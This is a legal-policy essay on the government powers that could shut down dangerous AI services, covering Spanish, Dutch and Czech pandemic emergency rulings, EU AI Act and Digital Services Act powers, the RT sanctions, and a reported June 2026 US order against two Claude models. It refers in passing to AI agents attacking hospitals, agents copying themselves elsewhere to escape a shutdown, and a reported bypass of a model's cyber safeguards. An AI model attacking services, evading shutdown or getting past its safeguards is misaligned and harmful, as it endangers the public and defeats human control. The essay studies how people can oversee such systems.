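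Spain's government declared a state of alarm by decree on 14 March 2020 and confined people to their homes except for listed purposes, such as buying food or going to work. No party objected. Santiago Abascal of the far-right Vox was the first party leader to call for a state of alarm, according to *Restricción intensa versus suspensión de derechos fundamentales en situaciones de emergencia* (Garrido López, 2026). All 52 Vox deputies voted for the first extension on 25 March, which passed with 321 votes. On 28 April Vox asked the Constitutional Court to strike down the decree. Congress extended the alarm six times in all, as Griglio notes.

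### The ruling on home confinement

The court ruled on 14 July 2021, by six votes to five. In the Tribunal Constitucional's *Sentencia 148/2021, de 14 de julio de 2021* (2021), the majority pointed out that people normally need no reason to be in the street, but the decree had made going out the exception. It held that a restriction that covered everybody and went this far in effect suspended the right to free movement, whatever the government called it, so the government should have declared a state of exception.

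The 1981 law names epidemics as a reason for a state of alarm, which was a difficulty for the majority. They answered that this epidemic had overwhelmed health services and stopped ordinary life, and that its effects now mattered more than its cause. They read "public order" to include the basic workings of society and the economy. Otherwise, they argued, a government could declare a state of alarm instead of a state of exception and avoid asking Congress first.

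The judges upheld the closure of schools, shops and restaurants. They described the business closures as a very severe limitation on the freedom to run a business, but not a general suspension of it, because many kinds of shop could stay open. Garrido López finds this inconsistent, since the closures affected tens of thousands of businesses. The court may have had little choice, because the constitution does not allow anyone to suspend that freedom, even in a state of siege. Calling the closures a suspension would have made them unlawful in any emergency.

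The judges did reject one part of the business rules. Three days after declaring the alarm, the government had authorised the health minister to "modify, extend or restrict" the closures. The judges removed "modify" and "extend" because the government has to tell Congress what an alarm involves, and a minister who could add restrictions alone would bypass that check. The judges did, however, accept a rule that let officials close any individual business whose conditions created a risk of infection.

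### Why five judges disagreed

The president of the court, Juan José González Rivas, argued that a right is suspended only when the competent authority formally declares it suspended. No authority had done so in March 2020, so in his view the right to free movement still applied, and the court should have asked whether the limits on it were proportionate.

Andrés Ollero argued that the three states are different tools, not steps of increasing severity, and that the state of exception was for political unrest. He had lived through several, when owning a duplicating machine could make someone a suspect. None of them had threatened the Holy Week crowds in his native Seville, but the virus had emptied the streets two years running. He also noted that a state of exception can last only 60 days, so a government that declared one at the start of the pandemic would have been telling people that it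 expected the crisis to be over in two months.

Juan Antonio Xiol Ríos doubted that a state of exception would have protected people better. Congress would have voted first, but the vote would have been to suspend the constitutional right itself, so people could no longer have relied on it in court.

The dissenters' argument seems stronger, at least for a disease. The first state of alarm lasted 14 weeks, well beyond the limit for a state of exception. The prior vote would also have changed little, because nine-tenths of Congress supported the alarm eleven days after it began.

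### The six-month extension

Spain's government declared another national state of alarm on 25 October 2020, with a curfew from 11 p.m. to 6 a.m. and limits on travel between regions. Congress extended it to 9 May 2021 in a single vote. Regional presidents decided which restrictions to apply and when.

In October 2021 Spain's Constitutional Court upheld the curfew because people could still move about during the day. But it struck down the six-month extension of the emergency and the delegation of powers to the regional presidents, according to Garrido López (2023) in *The rule of law in response to the COVID-19 emergency*. Congress had approved the extension without knowing which measures would apply or for how long, and had given up its chance to reconsider them. The prime minister had to appear before Congress only every two months and the health minister every month, while the regional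 presidents did not answer to Congress at all.

Earlier that month the court had also found that Congress's governing board violated the rights of Vox's deputies to scrutinise the government when it suspended parliamentary deadlines in the first weeks of the pandemic. *El estado de alarma en crisis*, a survey of these cases by the law professor Presno Linera, includes the judgment.

An AI emergency could easily raise the same problem. Parliament might approve "measures against dangerous AI systems" for six months and let a regulator decide what those measures are. The Spanish ruling suggests that the length of an extension should depend on the particular measures, so that parliament votes again on a block on one service when the reasons for it may have changed.

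### The court changes its mind

On 5 November 2024, in a case about a Galician health law, the Constitutional Court expressly abandoned its 2021 doctrine. It held that the severity of a measure does not turn a limitation of a right into a suspension of it. A state of alarm can therefore impose very severe limits on rights if they are proportionate, which is essentially what González Rivas had argued. Garrido López thinks the court would probably uphold the same home confinement today, although the 2021 judgment on the original decree still stands.

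Five judges objected that a government can now avoid the prior vote in Congress simply by not calling its measure a suspension. The law professor Álvarez García went further and saw an "extreme risk for democracy". Garrido López replies that a right that nobody has suspended keeps its full protection, so courts can still strike down excessive limits on it.

How far the new doctrine reaches beyond health is less certain. *De la limitación suspensiva a la limitación proporcional* (2026) calls the court's change an obiter dictum, a remark that was not necessary to its decision, and discusses the risk that it will spread from public health to any general interest. The court relied partly on the constitution's protection of public health, which would support an order during an attack on hospitals more clearly than one during an attack on banks. *¿A la tercera va la vencida?* interprets the judgment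 as also allowing a state of alarm to include measures that the 1981 law does not list. If that is right, it would help a government facing a danger nobody foresaw in 1981.

### A Spanish shutdown order

A Spanish government would probably declare a state of alarm, because it could do so in one cabinet meeting. It would need to show that the attack met one of the grounds in the 1981 law, which does not mention computers. The breakdown of essential services is a ground only if it coincides with another listed cause, such as a disaster or a shortage.

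In December 2010 Spain's air traffic controllers walked out and the government closed the country's airspace. It called this a "public calamity", declared a state of alarm and put the controllers under military authority. If a labour dispute can be a calamity, AI agents that shut down hospitals or the electricity grid presumably can too. A speaker in the 1978 debates on the constitution had described the state of alarm as a way to react quickly to "natural or technological" catastrophes. The break-in at Hugging Face would still fall well short of a calamity.

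During a state of alarm, the government can requisition property, temporarily take over industries and premises of any kind, and limit the use of services. Officials could use these powers to take control of a data centre near Madrid and disconnect the machines running the agents. Even the Constitutional Court's strict 2021 majority would probably have accepted this, since it accepted the closure of most shops. The court's 2024 doctrine would matter more for a block on every public chatbot, which would restrict the free expression of millions of users.

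Under the ruling on the health minister's powers, a decree that named two AI services and let the digital minister add others would be vulnerable to legal challenge. Only the cabinet can widen the restrictions, and it has to inform Congress. A safer decree would set a general criterion, such as whether a system is attacking essential services, and let officials apply it to individual systems as they find them.

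The government could also act without declaring a state of alarm. Spain's telecommunications law lets it temporarily take over networks and communications services in exceptional cases that affect public order or security. Like the British power to suspend network operators, this power would be more useful against an attack travelling over a network than against a chatbot.

A company would find it hard to challenge an alarm decree directly. Xiol Ríos explained that the decree has the force of a statute, so the ordinary administrative courts cannot annul it. Fifty deputies can take it to the Constitutional Court, as Vox did. The company would instead have to challenge the order that applied the decree to it and try to persuade the judge to refer the decree to the Constitutional Court.

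### The Dutch curfew, week by week

Garrido López counts the Netherlands among the countries that deliberately avoided their constitutional emergency regimes in the pandemic. The Dutch government based its curfew on the Extraordinary Powers of Civil Authorities Act. The government can activate a single emergency power in the act by royal decree, without declaring a state of emergency, if extraordinary circumstances make it necessary. It must then immediately send parliament a bill on whether the power should stay active.

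The Dutch cabinet announced a curfew on 20 January 2021, mainly because a more contagious variant of the coronavirus was spreading from Britain. The lower house debated it the next day, and a majority supported it. From Saturday 23 January people had to stay indoors between 9 p.m. and 4.30 a.m. Riots broke out in several cities over the following nights. On 8 February the government extended the curfew into early March.

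Viruswaarheid ("Virus Truth"), a group that opposed the pandemic restrictions, asked the district court in The Hague for interim relief. On 16 February the judge ordered the state to lift the curfew immediately. She held that the government could use the power only in an emergency, such as a dike breach, that was too sudden for the normal legislative process. The government had discussed a curfew earlier without introducing one, and parliament had had time to debate the curfew before it started.

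The state appealed the same day. That evening, before the curfew began, the appeal court suspended the judge's order, so the curfew stayed in force. The government meanwhile wrote a new statute to give the curfew a firmer legal basis, and both houses had passed it by Friday 19 February.

On 26 February the appeal court overturned the district court's ruling. It found that the government had been entitled to use the emergency power, because the new variant called for quick action and ordinary law did not allow a curfew. Viruswaarheid took the case to the Supreme Court, which rejected its appeal in March 2022, almost eleven months after the curfew ended on 28 April 2021.

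### Is a threat urgent after years of warnings?

Researchers and politicians have warned about dangerous AI for years. A company fighting a shutdown order could therefore borrow the district judge's argument and say that a government that had years to pass a proper law cannot use emergency powers to make up for its delay.

The appeal court's approach makes more sense. A dike breach is still an emergency even though the Dutch have been discussing dike breaches for centuries. Similarly, a government can expect that AI agents will attack a hospital one day but not know when, how or whose agents they will be. The government would have to show the judge what had changed that week, as the Dutch government did with the new variant.

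Emergency powers would be harder to defend against a gradual danger. If ministers used them because AI models had become somewhat better at hacking over the past year, a judge could reasonably ask why they had not gone to parliament. Michael Gove gave a similar reason for not using Britain's Civil Contingencies Act against Covid-19, which the government had seen coming.

The replacement statute could also make the next emergency harder to prove, because Dutch claimants can now point out that parliament passed it in three days. But the curfew stayed in force during those days, and lawmakers only had to give an existing measure a new legal basis. A law passed that quickly would have arrived at the end of the peak of the attack on Hugging Face.

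The curfew power only restricts being outdoors, so it is useless against software. A Dutch minister would probably use the Telecommunications Act, which includes emergency powers to give instructions to telecoms providers. Like the curfew power, these are activated by royal decree if extraordinary circumstances require it, so any challenge would naturally start with the curfew judgments.

### The Czech health ministry's measures

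The Czech government declared a state of emergency on 12 March 2020. At first the cabinet imposed restrictions under the Crisis Act. Later that month the health ministry took over and issued rules on movement and shops under the public health act.

Ondřej Dostál, a health lawyer, challenged the ministry's rules, and on 23 April the Municipal Court in Prague annulled four of them. It held that during a state of emergency, restrictions this broad had to come from the whole cabinet under the Crisis Act, not from a single ministry under public health law. The Czech Constitutional Court rejected a challenge to the declaration of emergency itself that same month, according to Garrido López.

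The Crisis Act provides for compensation when crisis measures cause damage, and critics suspected that the government had switched to the public health act to avoid paying it. A government shutting down an AI system could be tempted to do the same, because banks and factories that rely on the system might lose a great deal of money.

The Prague judges delayed the annulment of the restrictions until 27 April to give the government time to replace the rules. The government relaxed the limits on movement and reissued the restrictions on shops as cabinet decisions.

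In an AI crisis, the Czech cabinet could declare a state of emergency for any danger that seriously threatens lives, health, property or internal security. This is broader than Britain's fixed list of harms. The head of the national cyber security agency can also declare a "state of cyber danger", which would be quicker and suits orders to protect particular networks. But if the agency tried to block a popular chatbot nationwide, the Prague ruling would give the provider a good argument that the decision belonged to the cabinet.

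### What happens to the order afterwards

A final ruling on a shutdown order would probably come long after the attack was over. Spain's Constitutional Court ruled the Covid home confinement unconstitutional sixteen months after it began. The court said that the decree's unconstitutionality did not in itself entitle anyone to compensation. It also refused to reopen most of what the authorities had done under the decree, but made an exception for penalties. Cyprus Mail's *Spanish court rules COVID home confinement was unconstitutional* (2021) reported that the ruling opened the way to cancelling fines for breaking the lockdown.

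People fined for breaking the unconstitutional rule could therefore get their money back, while people who had obeyed it got nothing. This would give an AI company a reason to risk ignoring a shutdown order. If it later showed that the minister had used the wrong law, it might escape the fine, and it would have kept its customers throughout. A data centre operator would usually lose only one customer's business by complying, so it has less to gain from disobeying and may be the safer recipient of an order whose legal basis is doubtful.

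Spain's 1981 law allows people to claim compensation for damage from emergency measures if they were not responsible for the act that caused it. A clinic that lost its medical software in a shutdown could bring such a claim, though in 2023 the Supreme Court rejected one from a hospitality company over the pandemic closures. The provider of the agents that caused the crisis would have a much weaker claim.

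A ruling made during the attack could do more harm. The Dutch curfew applied only at night, so the judge's order to lift it had no practical effect in the hours before the appeal court stepped in. AI agents can work day and night, so if a data centre switched them back on at noon and the appeal court reversed the ruling at 8 pm, they would have had eight hours to copy themselves elsewhere.

The government's lawyers should therefore ask the judge for a delay like the one in Prague, in case they lose on the legal basis. They could also base the order on two statutes, if it meets the conditions of both. Citing two statutes would not have saved the Czech rules, because the health ministry could not sign on behalf of the cabinet.

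## The European Union: powers over AI models, platforms and broadcasters

Even when national law lets a government shut down an AI service, doing so may break European Union law, because EU rules limit what one member state can do to a company based in another. The EU can also act itself. In 2022 it banned two Russian state broadcasters six days after Russia invaded Ukraine, and since August 2026 it has been able to have an AI model withdrawn from the European market.

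The EU has no general state of emergency, but its treaties contain clauses for particular emergencies, such as an armed attack or severe economic difficulties. *‘Emergency Powers’ of the European Union* argues that these clauses already form the core of an emergency system, and discusses the European Parliament's proposal to add a general clause. None of the current clauses deals specifically with software, so in an AI crisis EU officials would probably turn first to the AI Act.

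### Which AI Act rules apply now

The AI Act became law in August 2024, but its rules take effect in stages. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act on 27 July 2026, postponing the duties for high-risk systems and adding two bans.

| Date | Rules that apply from then |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Bans on certain practices, such as social scoring |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties of companies that provide general-purpose models |
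| 2 August 2026 | The Commission's enforcement powers over those companies, the national procedure for risky systems, and most transparency rules |
| 2 December 2026 | Bans on systems that make realistic sexual images of people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material |
| 2 December 2027 | Duties for high-risk uses, such as recruitment and critical infrastructure |
| 2 August 2028 | Duties for high-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices |

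The stop-button requirement and the deployer's duty to suspend a risky system are among the rules for high-risk AI, so companies don't have to comply with either until December 2027 at the earliest.

### The national procedure for risky systems

National market surveillance authorities, such as Germany's Federal Network Agency, follow the steps in the European Commission's *Article 79*, part of its online guide to the Act:

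1. If an authority has sufficient reason to think that an AI system threatens people's health, safety or fundamental rights, it evaluates whether the system complies with the Act.
2. If the system does not comply, the authority orders the company to correct, withdraw or recall it. The authority chooses the deadline, which can be at most 15 working days.
3. If the company does not do enough, the authority provisionally bans or restricts the system in its own country and notifies the Commission and the other member states.
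4. If nobody objects within three months, the measure counts as justified and the other member states must act too. The period is 30 days if the system breaks one of the Act's bans.

If somebody objects, the Commission has six months from the notification to decide whether the measure was justified, or 60 days if the case concerns a banned practice. The national measure can stay in place in the meantime.

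Under the EU's general rules on product checks, a company normally has at least ten working days to respond before an authority makes an order. If the company then gets the full 15 working days to comply, a national ban could come five weeks after the evaluation. In an urgent case the authority can skip the first step and set a deadline of a few hours, so most of the delay would come from the evaluation. A company that breaks one of the Act's bans can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For most other violations the maximum is €15 million or 3%.

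The procedure has applied since 2 August 2026, but there are still few rules that a dangerous system could violate. According to a recital reproduced by Springlex (2024), the procedure covers high-risk systems, banned systems and systems that violate the transparency rules. The high-risk rules do not apply yet, and hacking is not on the list of banned practices. If AI agents were hacking hospitals today, the authority might evaluate them and find no violation. It could act much more easily against an app that made fake nude pictures of real people, because the Act has banned such apps since 2 December.

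Article 82 lets an authority order a company to remove the danger posed by a high-risk system, even if the system complies with the Act. This would be useful in an emergency, but the definition of a high-risk system is among the provisions that the EU postponed.

### Services reserved for the AI Office

The AI Office, part of the European Commission, now has exclusive responsibility for supervising ChatGPT, Claude, DeepSeek's chatbot and most other systems whose provider also developed the underlying model. It also supervises AI built into the largest online platforms and search engines. National authorities still supervise some systems, including those used in critical infrastructure, and can act against a bank or hospital that uses ChatGPT.

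A national authority that suspects OpenAI of breaking the AI Act with ChatGPT must ask the AI Office to look into it. The office has up to four months to say whether it will, but it must answer "without undue delay", so it should reply much sooner in a crisis. The authority cannot act against OpenAI under the Act in the meantime.

The AI Office has the same powers over these systems as a national authority, and some others. It can impose daily penalties of up to 5% of a company's average daily turnover until the company complies. For a company with €20 billion in annual turnover, that is about €2.7 million a day. EU product law also allows an authority to require that access to a website be restricted if nothing else removes a serious risk. Italy's privacy regulator lacked such a power when DeepSeek ignored its order. But the AI Office can use this power only to enforce the AI Act, so it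 too would need to show more than just that a chatbot was dangerous.

### Withdrawing a general-purpose model

Only the Commission enforces the rules on general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of tasks. The most capable of these models, and any others the Commission designates, count as posing "systemic risk" (European Parliamentary Research Service, 2026). Their providers have extra duties, such as evaluating the models and assessing the risks.

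Under Article 93 of the EU AI Act, the Commission may ask a model's provider to comply with its duties, reduce a systemic risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The AI Office can first hold a "structured dialogue" with the company and make the company's promises binding, but it does not have to. Article 93 sets no minimum notice, so the Commission could ask a company to withdraw a model the same day.

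Before requesting measures to reduce a systemic risk, the Commission must evaluate the model and find a serious and substantiated concern. Oddly, Article 93 does not set this condition for requesting a withdrawal, which is more drastic. A company would probably argue that the Commission cannot skip the evaluation by requesting the harsher measure. The Commission's best answer would be that it may request a withdrawal only where "necessary and appropriate", and that an evaluation could take too long.

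A company that ignores the request risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to the European Commission's *Article 101*. Before imposing the fine, the Commission must send the company its preliminary findings and give it at least 21 days to answer. The fine deters companies that want to stay in Europe, but because of this delay it cannot force a reluctant one to act the same day.

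In July 2026, the Commission gave itself the power to act faster. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets it order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, before it opens proceedings. To do so, there must be an urgent risk of serious damage, for example to health or safety, and the Commission must find that the provider appears to have infringed the Act. The regulation took effect on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

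This power may not have a secure legal basis. The Commission based the regulation on two articles that let it set detailed arrangements for evaluating models and for proceedings that may lead to a fine. Neither article mentions taking a model off the market. By contrast, Parliament and the Council wrote the Commission's power to order interim measures against online platforms into the Digital Services Act itself. A company could argue that the Commission has used procedural rules to create a power that only lawmakers could give it.

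The Commission could reply that lawmakers had already authorised it to request a withdrawal under Article 93, and that it had only set out how to do so urgently. To be safe, it should base an urgent order on both Article 93 and the interim measures provision. Citing Article 93 would also help with enforcement, because Article 101 expressly allows a fine for ignoring an Article 93 request but does not mention interim measures.

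The company could challenge the order in the EU's General Court. Unlike an objection in Germany, a challenge in the General Court does not normally suspend the order. To have it suspended, the company would have to ask the court's president for interim relief and show that it would otherwise suffer serious and irreparable harm.

### How the Commission has used its powers so far

In *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the European Commission calls technical dialogues with companies its "first tool of choice" and says that it may use its formal powers if the dialogues are not enough. The unit that evaluates models had 36 staff when the powers took effect, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). That could be enough for one crisis if the staff already knew the model well, but probably not if they had to start from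 scratch.

Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office sent model providers its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026. On 11 September, after questions about OpenAI's agents, a Commission spokesman said the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases. Cornelißen notes in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026) that the Commission had not previously mentioned a recall in connection with specific incidents.

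The July attack on Hugging Face happened three weeks before these powers took effect. Even if they had been in force, withdrawing a model from the European market would not have ended OpenAI's internal test. Brando Benifei, one of the European Parliament's lead negotiators on the AI Act, complained that the EU had learned of OpenAI's role from a company blog post, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026).

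Article 93 is better suited to a model that turns out to be dangerous when many European customers are already using it, for example because it helps people make a virus. If the provider cooperated and the model's weights were not open, withdrawing it would stop most of its use in Europe within hours.

### Online platforms in a crisis

EU negotiators added a crisis mechanism, Article 36, to the Digital Services Act in spring 2022, after Russia invaded Ukraine. It applies when extraordinary circumstances seriously threaten public security or public health in the EU or a significant part of it. A board of national regulators must first recommend action. The Commission can then require very large online platforms and search engines to assess whether their services contribute to the threat, limit any contribution, and report back.

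The measures must be strictly necessary and can last up to three months, extendable by up to three more. The Commission cannot choose them. If faked videos were telling people to flee a city, it could require TikTok to act, but TikTok would decide whether to label the videos, change its recommendations or remove accounts. A platform that breaks the Digital Services Act risks a fine of up to 6% of its worldwide turnover.

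The mechanism covers only services that have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU and that the Commission has formally designated. It could help with a chatbot built into a large social network, or with a separate chatbot if the Commission had designated it as a search engine. It would not cover an AI agent working through a company's private accounts, or the cloud servers the agent ran on. The Commission would also need the regulators' recommendation, which they could presumably give in an emergency video call.

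The Digital Services Act allows a temporary block, but the procedure is slow. The regulator in the provider's home country must give interested parties at least two weeks to comment, then ask a court there to order the block. The provider must have failed to end a violation that causes serious harm and involves a crime threatening people's lives or safety. A block lasts four weeks, and the court can allow the regulator to extend it. This might work against a chatbot that kept helping people plan attacks, if the Act covered it, but it would be of little use against a threat that had begun the same day.

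### Keeping goods and services moving

The Internal Market Emergency and Resilience Act, which has applied since 29 May 2026, is less relevant to an AI crisis than its name suggests. The EU adopted it after the pandemic, when member states had closed borders and stopped exports of masks to one another. If a crisis severely disrupts the single market, the Commission can propose an "emergency mode" of up to six months. The Council, where the national governments vote, can activate and extend it by qualified majority.

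During an emergency, the Act restricts export bans and other barriers between member states. The Commission can ask companies to provide information about supplies and to prioritise orders for goods the crisis has made scarce. If AI agents had paralysed Europe's ports, these measures could help hospitals get supplies by other routes. The Act does not let anybody shut down the agents. It also excludes some goods that might be scarce in such a crisis, including semiconductors covered by the EU's separate chips law.

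Article 122 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union is more flexible. It lets the Council adopt economic measures by qualified majority on a proposal from the Commission, without a vote in the European Parliament. In summer 2022 the Council used it to adopt a gas-saving plan sixteen days after the Commission's proposal. The Council might use Article 122 to ration computing power after an attack on data centres, since the shortage would be a supply problem. Ordering a company to withdraw a dangerous model would be harder to present as an economic measure.

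### The ban on RT and Sputnik

The EU's fastest shutdown of a communications service was a foreign policy measure. Russia invaded Ukraine on 24 February 2022. Three days later Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission president, announced that the EU would ban the Russian state broadcasters RT and Sputnik. The Council adopted the ban on 1 March, and it took effect the next day.

The Council needed two legal acts, and the European Parliament did not vote on either. The member states first agreed unanimously on a foreign policy decision under Article 29 of the Treaty on European Union. The Council then turned that decision into a directly binding regulation under Article 215 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which requires only a qualified majority.

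The regulation suspended the broadcasters' licences and banned anyone in the EU from broadcasting their content or helping to distribute it. The ban expressly covered cable and satellite companies, internet providers, video platforms and apps, so the Council could cut off RT without RT's cooperation. Some people still found the content on mirror sites, which are copies of a website at new addresses.

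RT France asked the General Court to annul the ban. The court's president refused to suspend the ban in the meantime on 30 March 2022, and the court rejected the case on 27 July. RT France argued that only national regulators could take a broadcaster off the air. The judges held that the Council could do so as part of the EU's foreign policy, and that separate national decisions could not have achieved the same result as quickly or uniformly.

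RT France also complained that the Council had not heard it before imposing the ban. The judges ruled that the Council did not have to, because the situation was extremely urgent and the ban had to come as soon as possible after the invasion to be effective. They also found the restriction on free expression proportionate. The Council had evidence that the Russian state controlled RT France and that the channel had supported the invasion. The ban was temporary, and the channel's staff could still do research and interviews in the EU. The judges also found that milder measures, such as a warning banner, would have been less effective.

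### Could sanctions reach an AI provider?

Sanctions could work against an AI company that a hostile government was using to attack Europe. The Council could copy the wording of the RT ban and forbid internet providers, app stores and cloud companies from helping to supply the company's services. It could do this within days, but any member state could veto it.

A 2019 sanctions regulation on cyberattacks already lets the Council freeze the assets of people and organisations responsible for serious attacks from outside the EU. It also forbids anyone in the EU to give them money or other economic resources. If the Council sanctioned an AI company this way, European customers could no longer pay for its subscriptions, and a European cloud company would probably have to stop renting it servers. A free chatbot hosted abroad could stay online, so the Council would also need a distribution ban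 like the one against RT to block it.

Sanctions are meant to influence or restrain people who threaten the EU's security or international peace, so an accident like the attack on Hugging Face would be a much weaker case for them. The member states would also be reluctant to sanction a large American company when they could ask the Commission to act under the AI Act. A provider that merely ignored privacy law, as DeepSeek did in Italy, would not qualify for sanctions.

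The Council would need proof of who was responsible. In the RT case, the General Court accepted fairly little evidence because of the urgency, but it still checked whether the Council had a solid factual basis. Anyone could watch the broadcasts and see how RT covered the war, but after an AI attack, investigators might take weeks to link the agents to a company and the company to a government.

### What member states may still do alone

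The AI Act creates EU powers but also limits national bans. According to its first recital, member states may not restrict the development, marketing or use of AI systems unless the Act explicitly authorises it. A national law that let ministers withdraw any dangerous chatbot could conflict with that rule. A police order to disconnect a server that was attacking a hospital probably would not, since the police could give the same order about any computer.

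National security is the main exception. The EU treaties leave it to each member state, and the AI Act does not affect national powers in this area. The Act also excludes AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. A commercial chatbot does not fall under that exclusion just because it has become dangerous, but a government can still use its own security powers against it.

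In 2020 the EU's Court of Justice described national security as protecting the essential functions of the state and the fundamental interests of society. AI agents that shut down the electricity grid would clearly threaten these, but a chatbot that gave bad medical advice would not. The court added that a government cannot escape EU law simply by invoking national security, so it would have to explain the threat to a judge. In the gravest cases, such as war or serious internal disturbances, Article 347 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union lets member states depart more widely from EU rules.

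### Blocking a provider based in another member state

An online service in the EU normally falls under the law of the country where its provider is based. Under this country-of-origin rule, in Article 3 of the 2000 E-Commerce Directive, other member states may not restrict the service for reasons the directive covers. OpenAI serves European users through an Irish company, so a French order to block ChatGPT would usually count as restricting an Irish service. The rule does not protect companies with no base in the EU, and DeepSeek says it has none.

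France could still impose a proportionate block if the service seriously threatened public security, public health, consumers or public policy, which includes fighting crime. France would first have to ask Ireland to act, and could go ahead only if Ireland did nothing or too little. It would also have to tell Ireland and the Commission that it intended to block the service. The directive sets no deadline for Ireland's answer, so France would have to judge how long to wait.

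In an urgent case, France could block the service first. It would then have to notify Ireland and the Commission as soon as possible and explain why it could not wait. The Commission would examine the block quickly and ask France to end it if it found the block broke EU law. France could easily justify the urgency if AI agents on an Irish-based service were locking hospitals out of their records, but it would struggle if officials had known about the problem for a month without contacting the Irish authorities.

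Courts and criminal investigators do not have to ask the home country first, so a French judge could order a block as part of a case about the attack. The directive does not cover data protection, so Italy's privacy regulator was able to use the GDPR's own procedures against chatbots. The country-of-origin rule did not apply when the French government blocked TikTok in New Caledonia, because the territory is outside the single market. A prime minister who blocked TikTok in mainland France would have to meet French law's requirement of exceptional circumstances and also rely on the directive's urgency exception.

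A member state must also direct its measures at particular services. Austria required online platforms to set up complaint procedures, and Google, Meta and TikTok objected because they were based in Ireland. In November 2023 the Court of Justice ruled in their favour, holding that a member state cannot use the exception to impose general rules on a category of services from other member states. An Italian decree-law could therefore create a power to block dangerous chatbots, but ministers would have to separately justify each block of a service based in Ireland.

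The notification matters even when everyone agrees that a service is dangerous. In 2019 the Court of Justice held that France could not enforce a licensing rule against Airbnb, which is based in Ireland, because France had not given notice of the rule. An AI company based in Ireland would probably use the same argument against a government that blocked its service and then failed to notify the Irish government and the European Commission.

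## The United States: the June 2026 order against two Claude models

On Friday 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop giving foreigners access to two new AI models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Within about five hours, the company had withdrawn them from everyone worldwide. The department used export control law, which normally governs exports such as the sale of advanced chips to China.

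### From release to withdrawal

Anthropic released Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on Tuesday 9 June. They are the same underlying model with different safeguards. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) describes Mythos 5 as better at finding and exploiting software flaws than any other model and almost all human experts. Anthropic therefore gave Mythos 5 only to a small group of organisations for defensive work, through a programme called Project Glasswing. It released Fable 5 to the public with extra safeguards, including smaller AI systems that block requests for help with cyberattacks.

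On Thursday evening Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, told the government that its researchers had found a way round some of Fable's safeguards. At least five other companies also contacted officials, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). An official said the administration spent hours early on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to pull the model, but a source at the company said the government phoned at 1 p.m. that day, gave it 90 minutes to take both models down because of a "national security threat", and would not explain the threat.

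The models were still online when the deadline passed. A letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick arrived at 5:21 p.m., and Fable's users lost access by about 10 p.m. The letter required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model. It threatened civil and criminal penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026).

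The order also covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign staff. Because the order took effect immediately and Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, the company cut off Americans' access to the two models as well. Its other models stayed online.

The worldwide shutdown was therefore a side effect of the order. A provider that had verified its customers' nationality could have complied and kept serving Americans, including any who were using the model to attack hospitals.

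### Was the model dangerous?

The government worried that anyone who got past Fable's safeguards would have the abilities of Mythos. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, said the bypass made a "cyber weapon" usable and that Anthropic had refused to fix the bypass or withdraw the model. The White House called the controls "a last resort after begging them for hours", according to IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic*. *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) gives another possible reason: a person familiar with the matter said officials suspected that a China-linked group had got into Mythos.

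Anthropic replied that the bypass was narrow and had revealed only a few minor, known software flaws. Testers had spent thousands of hours on Fable before its release without finding a method that defeated its safeguards generally. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) argued that if governments recalled a model over every narrow bypass, no developer could release a new one.

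Anthropic later tested whether other models could do what Fable had done in Amazon's report. In one case, Fable had written code showing how to exploit a flaw, and all eight other models the company tried could do the same, including Haiku 4.5, one of its own small models. Katie Moussouris, a security executive who read the report, told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with what was in it.

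Anthropic seems to have been right about this bypass, although it ran most of the published tests itself. It also reports that the Commerce Department's testing centre, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, found the safeguards extraordinarily strong. But those tests don't show whether a Chinese group had access to Mythos. Such access would have been a better reason for an urgent order.

### How access returned

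The government restored access to the models in stages. On 26 June Lutnick allowed approved organisations to use Mythos again, along with their foreign employees and Anthropic's. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that he kept the right to change the list of organisations "at any time". Fable stayed offline until he lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and it returned worldwide the next day.

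By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that stopped the reported method in more than 99% of cases, though it also blocked more harmless programming requests. The company promised to look for security risks, tell the government about malicious activity and work with it on standards for future releases. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) reported that it was unclear which changes had satisfied the department. Italy's data protection authority, by contrast, published its nine conditions when it let ChatGPT return in 2023.

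Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the controls if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its promises. Spencer Fane, a law firm that represented a customer suing over the order, points out in *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) that Lutnick's final letter set no criteria for reimposing the controls and did not guarantee Anthropic notice, a hearing or an appeal.

### The export control law

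The government did not publish the June order, but Bloomberg obtained it and published it four days later. Lutnick relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 and its regulations, which the department's Bureau of Industry and Security administers. These rules let the bureau send a company an "is informed" letter, a private notice that it now needs a licence for a particular export. The letter takes effect at once, without the public consultation that a new regulation normally requires. In August 2022 the bureau used one to restrict the chipmaker Nvidia's sales to China and Russia.

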